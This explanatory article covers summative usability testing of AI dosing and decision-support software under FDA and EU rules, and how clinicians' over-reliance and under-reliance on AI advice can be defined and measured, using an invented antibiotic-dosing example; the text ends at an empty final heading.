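# Summative usability testing of clinicians' reliance on AI recommendations under cognitive load

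## What a summative usability test is

A summative usability test is the last test of how people use a product before its maker releases it. In medicine, the product is a device or clinical software, and the participants are people like those who will use it at work. They use the finished design, usually in a simulated workplace with invented patients, so the maker can see whether they make mistakes that could seriously harm a real patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls this human factors validation testing.

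The test is harder to design for software that gives AI recommendations than for a device such as an infusion pump, because users may believe a false recommendation as well as find the software confusing. A clinician may follow advice that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject advice that is right (under-reliance). Either may happen more often under cognitive load, the demand that tasks and surroundings place on attention and working memory. Interruptions, tiredness and gaps in the patient's data can add to this load.

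In an invented example, a hospital's emergency physicians use a program that recommends the dose of an intravenous antibiotic for adults with a suspected severe infection. The program reads the patient's body weight and latest measure of kidney function from the record, because heavier patients need more of the drug and weak kidneys clear it more slowly. It displays a dose, the interval between doses and the two values it used. The physician can accept, change or dismiss the recommendation. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys, and too little lets the infection spread.

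Suppose a nurse enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, as 154, in a field meant for kilograms. The program scales the dose to weight, so it correctly calculates the dose for a 154-kilogram patient, which is 2.2 times the right amount for this one. Avoiding the overdose then depends on the physician noticing that the patient does not weigh 154 kilograms.

A study of the AI's accuracy would not settle that, because researchers only run the program on past patients' records and compare its doses with those of specialists or a reference formula. This shows how often the program errs, but not what physicians do when it errs. In a clinical trial, clinicians use the program on real patients, and investigators count outcomes such as kidney injury or death. A trial may show whether the program does good overall, but dangerous moments may be too rare to show up, and nobody may plant a wrong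 dose in a real patient's record to see what happens. Testers can stage those moments in a simulation. Usability testing can still overlap with a trial. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) advises makers to test in actual use where simulation is inadequate, and allows them to collect such data within a clinical study.

Designers run formative tests earlier, while they can still change the product, to find problems. A designer might sit beside a few physicians with a rough version of the dosing screen, ask them to think aloud, and stop to discuss each hesitation. This can reveal that nobody sees the weight in the corner, but it is a poor way to estimate how often physicians will miss it at work because, as the FDA cautions, participants in these sessions may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, and the prototype may differ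 from the final design.

### Interface, critical task and use error

The FDA defines "user interface" broadly, as every point of contact between user and device. This includes displays, controls, alarms, packaging, labels, training and the logic by which the device responds. For the dosing program, it would include the wording of the recommendation, where the patient's weight appears on the screen, any warning about an unlikely weight, and the training session that physicians attend.

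A critical task is a user task that would or could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, and the FDA counts compromised medical care as harm. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that the maker did not expect. Under the 2016 definition, it must also lead to a result the user did not expect, it must have caused harm or be capable of causing it, and device failure must not be its only cause. Opening the program from the wrong patient's record easily fits this definition, but following a wrong recommendation fits less easily because the program contributed to the mistake.

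Makers find their critical tasks through a use-related risk analysis, a table with a row for each user task. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), of the FDA's human factors team, showed the recommended layout in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, a public session on a guidance of the same name. For the dosing program, a shortened version might begin like this:

| User task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Critical? | Risk control | Check in the test |
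|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the program for the right patient | Opens it from another patient's record | Dose unsuited to this patient's kidneys | Yes | Name and age beside the dose | Simulated case with two similar names |
| Check the weight and kidney value behind the dose | Overlooks an impossible weight | Overdose, kidney damage | Yes | Weight beside the dose, warning outside a set range | Simulated case |
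| Print the dosing summary | Prints it twice | None | No | None | None |

Engineers normally define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For use errors, the FDA gives more weight to severity, reasoning that probability is very hard to determine and that many use errors are discovered only when people try the device. A slip that might occur once in ten thousand orders still makes a task critical if it could kill someone. The table also changes with the design. Fiala and Maiorana describe it as a living document that the maker updates whenever new hazards are found.

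### The FDA's rules for the test

The FDA's current human factors guidance is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which it revised on 3 August 2026 for the first time in ten years. Citing the agency's revision history, the consultancy Research Collective reports that the FDA updated definitions, rewrote the section on documentation, and removed a model report outline. None of these changes concerns test design. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), from the consultancy Emergo by UL, also describes expectations for validation testing as fundamentally unchanged. The 2016 design rules therefore still apply, but makers writing a test plan now should take their definitions from the new text.

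Many of those new definitions come from IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. It calls the final test a "summative evaluation", which is done at the end of interface development and should produce objective evidence of safe use. The standard's terms overlap with the FDA's but do not match them exactly. In 2016 the FDA warned that some definitions of "summative usability testing" leave out essential parts of its own validation test, so calling a test summative is not enough to satisfy an FDA reviewer.

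The test must use the final interface, including the labels, instructions and training. If the maker of the dosing program later moves the patient's weight to another part of the screen, the test no longer covers the screen physicians will see.

Participants must represent the people who will use the device. The maker's employees may not take part, except in the rare case that all users work for the maker. Participants should also live in the United States, because clinical practice, language and units of measure differ elsewhere. Units matter for a program that can mistake pounds for kilograms. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user population, and may expect more for some types of device. Populations are distinct when they do different tasks with the device or when their characteristics would probably change how they interact with it. If only emergency physicians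 used the program, the maker would need at least 15 participants. If pharmacists also reviewed the doses on their own screen and nurses used the program to prepare the infusion, the maker would need at least 45.

The test should include every critical task, in the order the work naturally runs, and the maker must define success for each task beforehand. It should also include rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm. This matters a great deal for software that gives advice, because a good program is rarely wrong. Suppose the dosing program errs in one recommendation out of a hundred, and 15 physicians handle four ordinary cases each. The chance that all 60 recommendations are correct is about 55 percent, and the maker could then finish the test with perfect results but no evidence on over-reliance.

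Test conditions must be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. The FDA's examples include dim lighting, multiple alarms, distractions and multitasking, where these might affect how people use the interface. Summative tests include cognitive load because of this requirement, and the manufacturer must use its own risk analysis to decide how much to simulate.

The moderator does not interfere during the session. Participants may consult the instructions if they would have them at work, but nobody tells them to. The FDA does not accept thinking aloud at this stage, because it does not reflect actual use. It could greatly distort a test of AI advice, because a physician who has to justify each step out loud may look for reasons and so check a weight that a silent, hurried colleague would overlook. Training can also distort the result, so it should resemble what real users will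 get. Some time should pass between training and test, since people forget. An hour is sometimes enough, but the gap should be a day or more where forgetting is itself a source of risk.

The test should catch problems whether or not users know they have erred. A physician who has just ordered an overdose on the program's advice will usually think the case went well, so observers record what participants do. Afterwards, the testers ask about what performance cannot reveal, such as whether a physician knows which weight the program uses. They also interview participants about their errors, difficulties and close calls (moments when someone struggled or slipped but recovered in time). The interview matters because the same wrong order can have different causes. One physician might miss the weight, while another might see it but assume the program had checked it. Moving the weight on the screen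 would help only the first.

The FDA considers task time meaningful only where speed matters clinically, and asks makers not to time tasks they have not defined in advance as time-critical. A maker who wants to use time spent on the evidence as a sign of careful checking should raise this in the draft test plan, which the agency encourages makers to submit for comment before testing begins.

The test results should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and that a better interface could prevent or reduce. If they show such errors, the manufacturer cannot simply promise extra training or clearer instructions without further data to prove that the remedy works.

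### What the maker has to submit

Not every maker has to send the FDA a summative test. The guidance that Fiala and Maiorana presented, the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), came out on 29 May 2026, and the agency has expected submissions to follow it since 1 August. Like all such guidance it is not legally binding. It sorts submissions into three categories:

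- Category 1 is mainly for a modified device whose interface, users, uses, surroundings, training and labels stay the same. The maker sends a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 is for a device with no critical tasks, for a modification that neither adds nor affects any, or for a case where test data seem unnecessary for other reasons. The maker explains why.
- Category 3 calls for a full report, including the summative test.

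In the 2022 draft, a new device with any critical task went into Category 3, and so did a modified device if the change added a critical task or affected an existing one. Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the final version adds a step where the maker may argue that the agency does not need test data, based on a history of safe use, a simple interface or adequate existing controls. The maker of a new dosing program would struggle to make this case, because the program has critical tasks and no history of use. Complexity is harder to judge. Maiorana declined to define it, and said that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what the word means. Lenz advises companies to be ready to hand over their results even if they believe they need not submit them, because reviewers expect to see them.

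The categories affect only the paperwork. Fiala said that a Category 1 device faces the same standard of validation testing as a similar Category 3 device.

One of the FDA's examples for Category 1 is questionable when the concern is reliance. In it, a company improves the algorithm of a program that detects lesions in the gut but doesn't change the interface, so it submits no new human factors test data. That is sensible for buttons and displays, but people also adjust their trust to the advice they get. If a new version of the dosing program erred less often, or in different patients, physicians might check it less or look for the wrong mistakes, even if the interface stayed the same.

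### When decision support software is a device

All of this concerns devices, and some decision support software is legally not a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional with recommendations and not replace or direct that person's judgment. Its maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

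The dosing program resembles one of the FDA's examples, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for that software as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The dosing program also uses simple data, but it would probably count as a device because the first antibiotic dose for a severe infection looks like a critical, time-sensitive decision. In the FDA's view, software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Even a maker who relies on the exemption may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review that basis.

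The argument about time rests on automation bias, which the FDA describes as people's propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. The bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because nothing prompted them (errors of omission). The FDA says it grows when action is urgent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls this point controversial because physicians make urgent decisions all the time and the FDA cites only one paper, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. That paper is weak evidence for a claim about clinicians and leaves the size of the effect open, which is a reason to measure it in the people who will use the software.

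### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. This requirement is weaker than the FDA's in one respect, because it concerns what overseers can know and do, and a physician who knows about automation bias can still order 2.2 times the right dose at four in the morning.

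Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most AI software that counts as a medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act because an outside body has to assess it before sale. The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act, and the agreement behind it moved the date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed a reform of device law under which the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote on simplifying the device regulations in December 2026.

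## When following wrong AI advice is a use error

Observers in a summative test record use errors, so the test covers over-reliance only if following wrong advice counts as a use error. Suppose a physician orders an overdose that the dosing program recommended. If the maker blames the program alone, the event is left to accuracy testing, where the maker may already have accepted that 3 recommendations in 100 are wrong. Nobody then finds out how many of those errors physicians would catch. If the maker treats the order as a use error, it has to look for a cause in the interface and reduce the risk there.

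The FDA wrote its definition of use error for devices in general. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* argues more broadly that most principles for developing and evaluating devices predate medical AI and do not address its specifics. The definition quoted below is from 2016, and Research Collective does not mention use error among the definitions the FDA changed in August 2026.

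### The definition, clause by clause

A use error begins with an act or omission "different from that expected by the manufacturer". This definition is hard to apply to a program that gives advice, because the manufacturer expects physicians to follow the advice most of the time. It also expects them to reject wrong advice, or at least says so when it describes the program as support for the physician's judgment. The definition therefore covers over-reliance only if the manufacturer has stated that second expectation. If the instructions never mention checking the weight, the manufacturer could argue that a physician who ordered the overdose did what was expected, and careless instructions would then lead to fewer recorded use errors. To prevent this, the test plan should list in advance what physicians are supposed to check.

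A wrong action can be a use error even if the maker predicted it. In the FDA's risk table, as Fiala and Maiorana showed it, the column for possible use errors lists the wrong actions that the maker predicts. "Expected" therefore can't mean "predicted" here. If it did, a maker who knew that physicians tend to trust the program could never record over-reliance as a use error.

The result must also differ from what the user expected. A physician who orders 2.2 times the right dose expected the dose to be safe, so over-reliance meets this condition almost by definition. The act must also have caused harm or be capable of causing it, which excludes some over-reliance. If the program recommends a dose 2 percent too high and the physician orders it, the advice was wrong but the patient is in no danger.

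The last condition, that the result was "not caused solely by device failure", depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the maker states that the program's doses are right 97 times in 100. One view is that the other 3 are not failures, because the program performs as stated. The clause then excludes none of those errors, and even one that no physician could have noticed might count as a use error. The other view is that every wrong output is a failure. The FDA used the word this way in an order on software that marks possible lesions on the video during an endoscopy of the gut, which lists false positives and false negatives as results of "algorithm failure" (Federal Register, 2023).

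On both views, the tester has to establish whether the physician could have caught the error with the information and time available. If a wrong output is a failure, the answer depends on the word "solely", because the failure is the sole cause only when the physician had no means of catching it. If a wrong output is not a failure, the first clause still excludes cases where nothing showed the dose to be wrong, because the maker could not have expected a physician to reject it. The FDA's 2016 guidance allows for mixed causes by including a separate group of hazards related to both use and device failure.

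The endoscopy order supports this reading. It lists "False positive or false negative due to user overreliance on the device" as a separate risk from algorithm failure. The maker has to control algorithm failure with performance testing, software checks and labeling, and over-reliance with labeling and a usability assessment. The order covers one type of device and does not mention the definition of use error, but it shows that the FDA has already treated over-reliance as a usability problem.

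A maker might argue that unchecked orders are "abnormal use", which the FDA treats separately from use error. According to Research Collective, the revised definition covers a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. A tired physician who overlooks a weight does not meet this definition, because the omission is not deliberate. If physicians click through the screen out of habit, the maker could still change the program to withhold the dose until someone confirms an unlikely weight. The 2016 guidance lists inappropriate user habits as a source of hazards that makers should anticipate.

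Under-reliance fits the definition of use error more easily. If the recommended dose is right and the physician halves it, the device has not failed, and neither the manufacturer nor the physician expected the infection to go untreated.

### Four versions of a wrong dose

Whether a physician could have caught an error depends largely on where the contrary evidence is. The table gives four versions of a wrong recommendation from the dosing program.

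| Contrary evidence | What happens | Use error to follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the same screen | The program uses 154 kilograms and shows 70 kilograms, from last month's clinic visit, beside it | Yes |
| One click away | The program shows 154 kilograms, and the earlier weight is under a "details" button | Yes, if physicians have time and a reason to click |
| Nowhere | The laboratory has swapped two blood samples, so a patient with failing kidneys appears to have healthy ones | No |
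| Only across many patients | The program recommends 20 percent too little for patients whose kidneys clear the drug unusually fast | No, for any single order |

When both weights are on the screen, a physician who orders the dose has missed something in plain view. The cause may be haste, poor layout or trust in the program, and the interview after the case should help tell these apart.

When the earlier weight is one click away, the order is a use error, because program failure was not its only cause and the most likely remedy is to move the earlier weight onto the main screen. The physician had the means to check the weight and did not use them, but this does not help the maker. Some patients do weigh 154 kilograms, and a physician ordering from a workstation down the hall may see no reason to open the details. The FDA's term is "use error" rather than "user error", and calling an event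 a use error does not mean blaming the physician.

It is sensible to count a check as a means of verifying the advice only if a representative user could do it at the normal pace of the work. If every conceivable check counted, such as telephoning the patient's family doctor or weighing the patient again, every wrong order would be a use error and the word "solely" would have no effect. Reweighing a patient takes a minute or two and may fall within the limit, depending on the department. Repeating a blood test takes much longer, and the first dose for a severe infection cannot wait for it.

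Following the dose based on the swapped blood sample is therefore not a use error. The physician has never seen the patient before, the record holds no earlier kidney values, and the patient has no visible sign of kidney disease. The program has not failed either, since it calculated correctly from the value it received. The maker and the hospital still have to deal with the hazard, but a usability test would only show that physicians cannot detect an error when nothing available to them reveals it. MedTech Intelligence's *The Human Side of AI Medical Devices* describes both over-reliance and under-reliance as human factors failures, which is too broad for a case like this, where the physician followed a wrong recommendation but a clearer display of the same data would not have changed the outcome.

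### Errors that show only across many patients

The underdosing error is harder to judge because the evidence exists but is spread across many patients. No single dose looks wrong, but over several months more of the affected patients would stay infected, and a physician who kept count might notice. One might hope that experienced clinicians would notice the pattern and stop trusting the program for such patients.

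Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested a much easier version of this problem on 223 physicians in two preregistered online experiments. The physicians treated invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug, but the labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. Each physician saw 60 patients in random order, 30 with each label. They chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

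In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct rating |
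|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: mean rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: mean rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the group falsely labeled less sensitive than in the other group. Each untreated patient's chance of recovery was 50 percentage points lower, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries per physician in that group. Vinas and colleagues did not detect a link between how often physicians gave the drug and either their general attitude to AI or how reliable they thought this AI was, but they measured both opinions only in the first experiment and only by questionnaire.

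Following the labels also distorted the evidence that could have shown physicians the labels were wrong. A typical physician gave the useless drug to about 23 patients labeled highly sensitive and 11 of the others. Because 70 percent recovered in both groups, the physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second. Anyone who remembered the successes but did not work out the rates would conclude that the labels were right. Consistent with this account, physicians who gave the drug more often to patients labeled less sensitive also rated it as more effective for them. However, the researchers note that their design cannot prove that one caused the other.

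The experiments do not show how much of this was due to AI, because every participant saw labels that came from an AI. Labels from a colleague or a printed guideline might have had the same effect. The rating of 47 for a useless drug in patients whom the AI had called less sensitive also suggests a more general difficulty in judging treatments when most patients recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues concede that the task was artificial and that the physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, may have been sensible to defer to the AI. They never told participants whether the AI had been validated. Physicians might do better with a familiar disease and a full patient history.

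On the other hand, a program's errors can be harder to notice in real work. The participants saw every outcome immediately and had nothing else to attend to, whereas an emergency physician may never learn whether a patient recovered on the ward. If physicians struggled to detect a false pattern in 60 consecutive patients with instant feedback, a maker should not count on them to find a 20 percent underdose in a subgroup. The maker has to look for such errors itself by checking the program's accuracy in each patient group before release and monitoring it afterwards.

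### The task a test must contain

The maker can now define the critical task as **detecting and rejecting a wrong recommendation when the means to do so exist**. The condition about means keeps the test fair by excluding cases like the swapped blood sample, which a physician could catch only by luck. To meet it, the test designers have to write down what evidence would expose each wrong recommendation they stage and where a physician would find that evidence.

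A usability test can cover how physicians detect errors, even though detection is mostly mental. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA traces hazards to interfaces that cause users to fail to perceive, read, interpret, understand or act on information correctly. Evaluators can divide the detection task into the same steps, each with its own likely failure and remedy.

*Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mathias et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) recommends that makers define the users, the context and the division of tasks between human and system, according to TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices*. For the dosing program, this means deciding who is responsible for noticing an impossible weight. If the maker assumes that the physician will check the weight and the physician assumes that the program has, nobody checks it. In the use-related risk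 analysis, the maker could divide the task into the four rows below, all of which would be critical.

| User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Risk control | Check in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the weight behind the dose | Reads only the dose | Order for 154 kilograms, patient of 70 | Weight in large type beside the dose | Simulated case with a wrong weight |
| Recognize that the weight is wrong | Assumes the program has verified it | Same | Earlier weight beside it, training that assigns this check to the physician | Same case, then a question about who checks the weight |
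| Reject or correct the dose | Notices the problem but cannot find how to change the dose | Same, or a delayed dose | "Change" button beside the dose | Same case |
| Follow a correct dose that looks unusual | Halves the dose for a patient who does weigh 154 kilograms | Too little drug for a severe infection | Date and source of the weight on the screen | Simulated case with a correct weight of 154 kilograms |

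The last row is there because a physician who distrusted every high dose would pass the first three. At the FDA's public session in July 2026, Maiorana said the last column of the analysis should let a reader trace each entry to the final test. A reviewer could therefore start from "assumes the program has verified it" and find the simulated case that would reveal that assumption.

Mathias and colleagues identify seven risks, which a maker can use as prompts when listing possible errors. Four of them lead to rows like those above: misunderstood outputs, misplaced trust, automation bias and "indication creep", the spread of a device to uses its maker did not intend, such as a physician using the adult dosing program for a teenager. The others are loss of skill, stress caused by the technology, and errors that arise when the system changes or has several operating modes. A session of an hour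 or two before release is unlikely to reveal lost skills. Mathias and colleagues also recommend watching for over-reliance and misuse once the product is in use. Their advice draws on existing standards, the research literature and discussions with experts. They have not yet tested it on actual devices, which they describe as their next step.

### Interpretation tasks in the FDA's draft on AI

The FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), proposes more specific advice. It was still a draft when Henry and Forton (2026) discussed it for Emergo by UL in February, and it is also described as a draft in EMPIANA's slides of 1 August 2026, *UUX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte* (2026). Until the FDA issues a final version, the draft only indicates what its reviewers may look for.

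Appendix D of the draft covers usability evaluation. According to EMPIANA, the FDA wants validation testing to include the information that makers provide for transparency, even when the tasks involved do not qualify as critical. *Impact of the New FDA Guidance (December 2025)* (2025), by the consultancy Design Science, draws a similar conclusion from the draft as a whole. It argues that AI-enabled devices give users complex tasks that depend on knowledge, and that makers must evaluate how users interpret information as well as how they operate the device.

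For the dosing program, one such interpretation task is understanding that the program takes the weight from the record without verifying it. A maker might leave this task off the list of critical tasks, because misunderstanding it harms nobody until the record contains a wrong weight. But a physician who has misunderstood it is unlikely to detect that error. Testing the interpretation separately helps explain a failure in the simulated case. It cannot replace that case, because a physician may answer the question correctly and still overlook the wrong weight of 154 kilograms in a busy department.

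Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA defines transparency as communicating relevant facts about a device's design and performance in a way that people can understand and act on, and asks makers to confirm that users understand the key facts in the relevant contexts. It adds that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so a line on the dosing screen stating that recorded weights are sometimes wrong would be a weak defense. The FDA also warns that badly designed explanations of a model's output could significantly mislead users. A neat panel listing "weight: 154 kg" and "kidney function: normal" as reasons for the dose might make the recommendation look better checked than it is.

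The FDA also notes that appropriate transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device. But willingness is a poor measure of safety, because physicians who use a program more readily may also follow it more readily when it is wrong. A test can show whether the information helps them tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if it includes cases with wrong recommendations.

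### When the algorithm changes and the screen does not

The task of detecting and rejecting wrong AI advice can change after the usability test is over. This is a problem in the FDA's lesion-detection example, where the company changes only the algorithm and submits a short summary without new test data. In the sample summary that Fiala and Maiorana showed, the company also states that no additional risk controls are needed.

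There is a good case for asking no more than that. The doctor still watches the same video and sees the same kind of marker, so an earlier test of whether doctors notice and understand the marker remains valid. If the new algorithm missed more lesions, performance testing should reveal that. Requiring a new study for every update would also delay improvements, leaving patients with the worse version in the meantime.

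Some arithmetic also supports the FDA's position. The share of cases in which physicians follow a wrong recommendation is the program's error rate times the share of its errors that they follow. Suppose the dosing program errs in 5 percent of cases and physicians follow a fifth of those errors, so 1 patient in 100 receives a wrong dose. If an update cuts the error rate to 1 percent, physicians could stop checking altogether and no more patients would receive a wrong dose than before. But if the error rate falls only to 4 percent, the benefit disappears once physicians follow a quarter of the errors.

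That calculation treats all errors as equally easy to catch and equally harmful, but an update can change how easy errors are to catch and how much harm they do. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians sorted deposits in the neck arteries into types, with and without help from a language model. With DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings, about 4 percent, were right without the AI and wrong with it, mostly in adjacent categories. Some of the 33 may have occurred because people do not always give the same answer twice. Still, an average accuracy figure would hide the new mistakes and where they were concentrated.

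After an update, physicians used to the old version might keep looking for its mistakes. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians were slow to revise their view of an AI even when they saw every outcome, so there is little reason to expect a quick adjustment. No study described here has tested this with an actual update, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The FDA's example also depends on the labeling staying the same, which may be hard to achieve. The 2023 order requires the labeling of this type of software to summarize the results of its performance testing, and a real improvement in detection would probably change those results. Mathias and colleagues recommend that makers tell users about changes to a system so that they can adapt their work. A maker who did so through new instructions or training could no longer qualify for the short summary on the grounds that only the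 algorithm had changed.

A maker can check with little work whether an update needs a new test. It can run the old and new versions on the same past records, pick out the cases that only the new version gets wrong, and check where a physician would find the contrary evidence. For example, the dosing program's old errors might have come from wrong weights, which are displayed beside the dose, while its new errors come from outdated kidney values, whose dates are one click away. The new errors would be harder for physicians to catch, even though the screen is the same.

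## How reliance on AI advice is measured

Once the maker has defined the task as detecting and rejecting wrong recommendations, it has to quantify what physicians do. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same test.

A hypothetical study of the dosing program makes these measures easier to compare. Thirty emergency physicians each treat ten simulated patients, five in a quiet room and five under cognitive load, with interruptions and other patients waiting. In each set of five, the program recommends the right dose four times and a dangerous overdose once. It errs much more often than a real program would, so that the testers have enough wrong advice to count. The physicians see each recommendation from the start, as they would at work, and either follow it or order a different dose.

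| | Quiet | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed | 6 of 30 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 12 of 120 (10%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
| All recommendations followed | 114 of 150 (76%) | 114 of 150 (76%) |

### Trust and agreement

Asking physicians how much they trust the program is not enough to measure reliance, because people do not always act on their trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behavior. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone and reliance as acting on their advice. A physician who distrusts the program may still follow it when there is no time to work out the dose, and one who trusts it may reject a dose that looks absurd.

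A questionnaire can also miss a change in behavior. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. But when participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, those who saw the highlighted words switched to the AI's answer 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the others. The difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the result needs repeating. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Such ratings may still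 help explain an error when participants are interviewed afterwards.

Agreement is how often the final decision matches the AI's advice. Eight of the 22 experiments reported it. In the invented study, physicians under load accepted six more overdoses, twice as many as without load, but they also rejected six more correct doses. Agreement was therefore 76 percent in both conditions, and a manufacturer who looked only at agreement would conclude that load made no difference.

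Another weakness of measuring agreement is that the physician might have ordered the same dose without the program. A physician who calculates the dose by hand from the recorded weight of 154 kilograms arrives at the same overdose, so the order matches the advice even though the advice did not cause it.

### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people used cockpit computer aids in the 1990s. In their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, automation bias is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition also includes the two kinds of error that the FDA describes, commission (acting wrongly because the system advised it) and omission (missing what the system did not point out).

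One overdose can involve both an omission error and a commission error. Suppose the dosing program warns about recorded weights above 160 kilograms. A physician who has come to depend on the warning may not notice a wrong weight of 154 kilograms (an omission error) and then order the dose the program recommends (a commission error). Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong recommendations followed, is broader than commission errors because it also counts physicians who would have chosen the same dose without the program. Automation bias does not include under-reliance.

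In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and a colleague at NASA put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today (2000) reported that those who relied on instruments alone had a far better response rate. *Automation*, a report for NASA, compares performance on the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the omission errors to the aid, because people without one did not show the same pattern. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not err.

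This design is useful for a maker who wants to measure omission errors. People overlook things without any program, so the testers need to know how often physicians miss the same wrong weight when they work alone. The effect of the program is the difference between the two rates:

**omission effect = share who miss the problem with the program − share who miss it without the program**

Interviews may give an inaccurate account of how physicians made their decisions. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. A physician may likewise sincerely recall checking a weight without having done so. Pilots in the study who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to increase accountability had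 no significant effect. Careful people may already feel more accountable, so the study does not show that reminding physicians of their responsibility would help.

Researchers have since found the same bias in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Drops this large make it very likely that the suggestions strongly influenced the readers, but without the readers' unaided answers, one cannot tell which individual errors the suggestions caused.

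Language models may worsen automation bias because they write fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. The trial supports the existence of the bias but does not show whether fluent writing makes it worse.

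### The two error rates

The most direct measures are the two rates in the invented study:

**over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ wrong recommendations shown**

**under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ right recommendations shown**

Over-reliance rises from 20 to 40 percent under load, and under-reliance from 10 to 15 percent. These figures are easy to explain and correspond to events that can harm a patient. Testers need to report both, because physicians who rejected every recommendation would have an over-reliance rate of zero. Researchers often don't report both. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 measured over-reliance in this way and only eight measured under-reliance.

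If a program erred in 3 of every 100 recommendations, these rates of over-reliance would lead to about 1.2 wrong doses per 100 patients under load and 0.6 in quiet. Physicians under load would also reject about 15 correct recommendations per 100 patients. Under-reliance could therefore be much more common than over-reliance, although many of those rejections might do little harm.

The rates don't measure the severity of errors, since an order for 2.2 times the right dose counts the same as one for 1.3 times. They also don't show whether a physician who followed a right dose had checked it, so the testers have to record that separately. A physician who rejects an overdose may still order a different wrong dose, so the testers should also examine the final order. Each over-reliance rate is based on only 30 decisions, so the maker needs a statistical test before it can attribute the rise to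 cognitive load.

### Telling right advice from wrong

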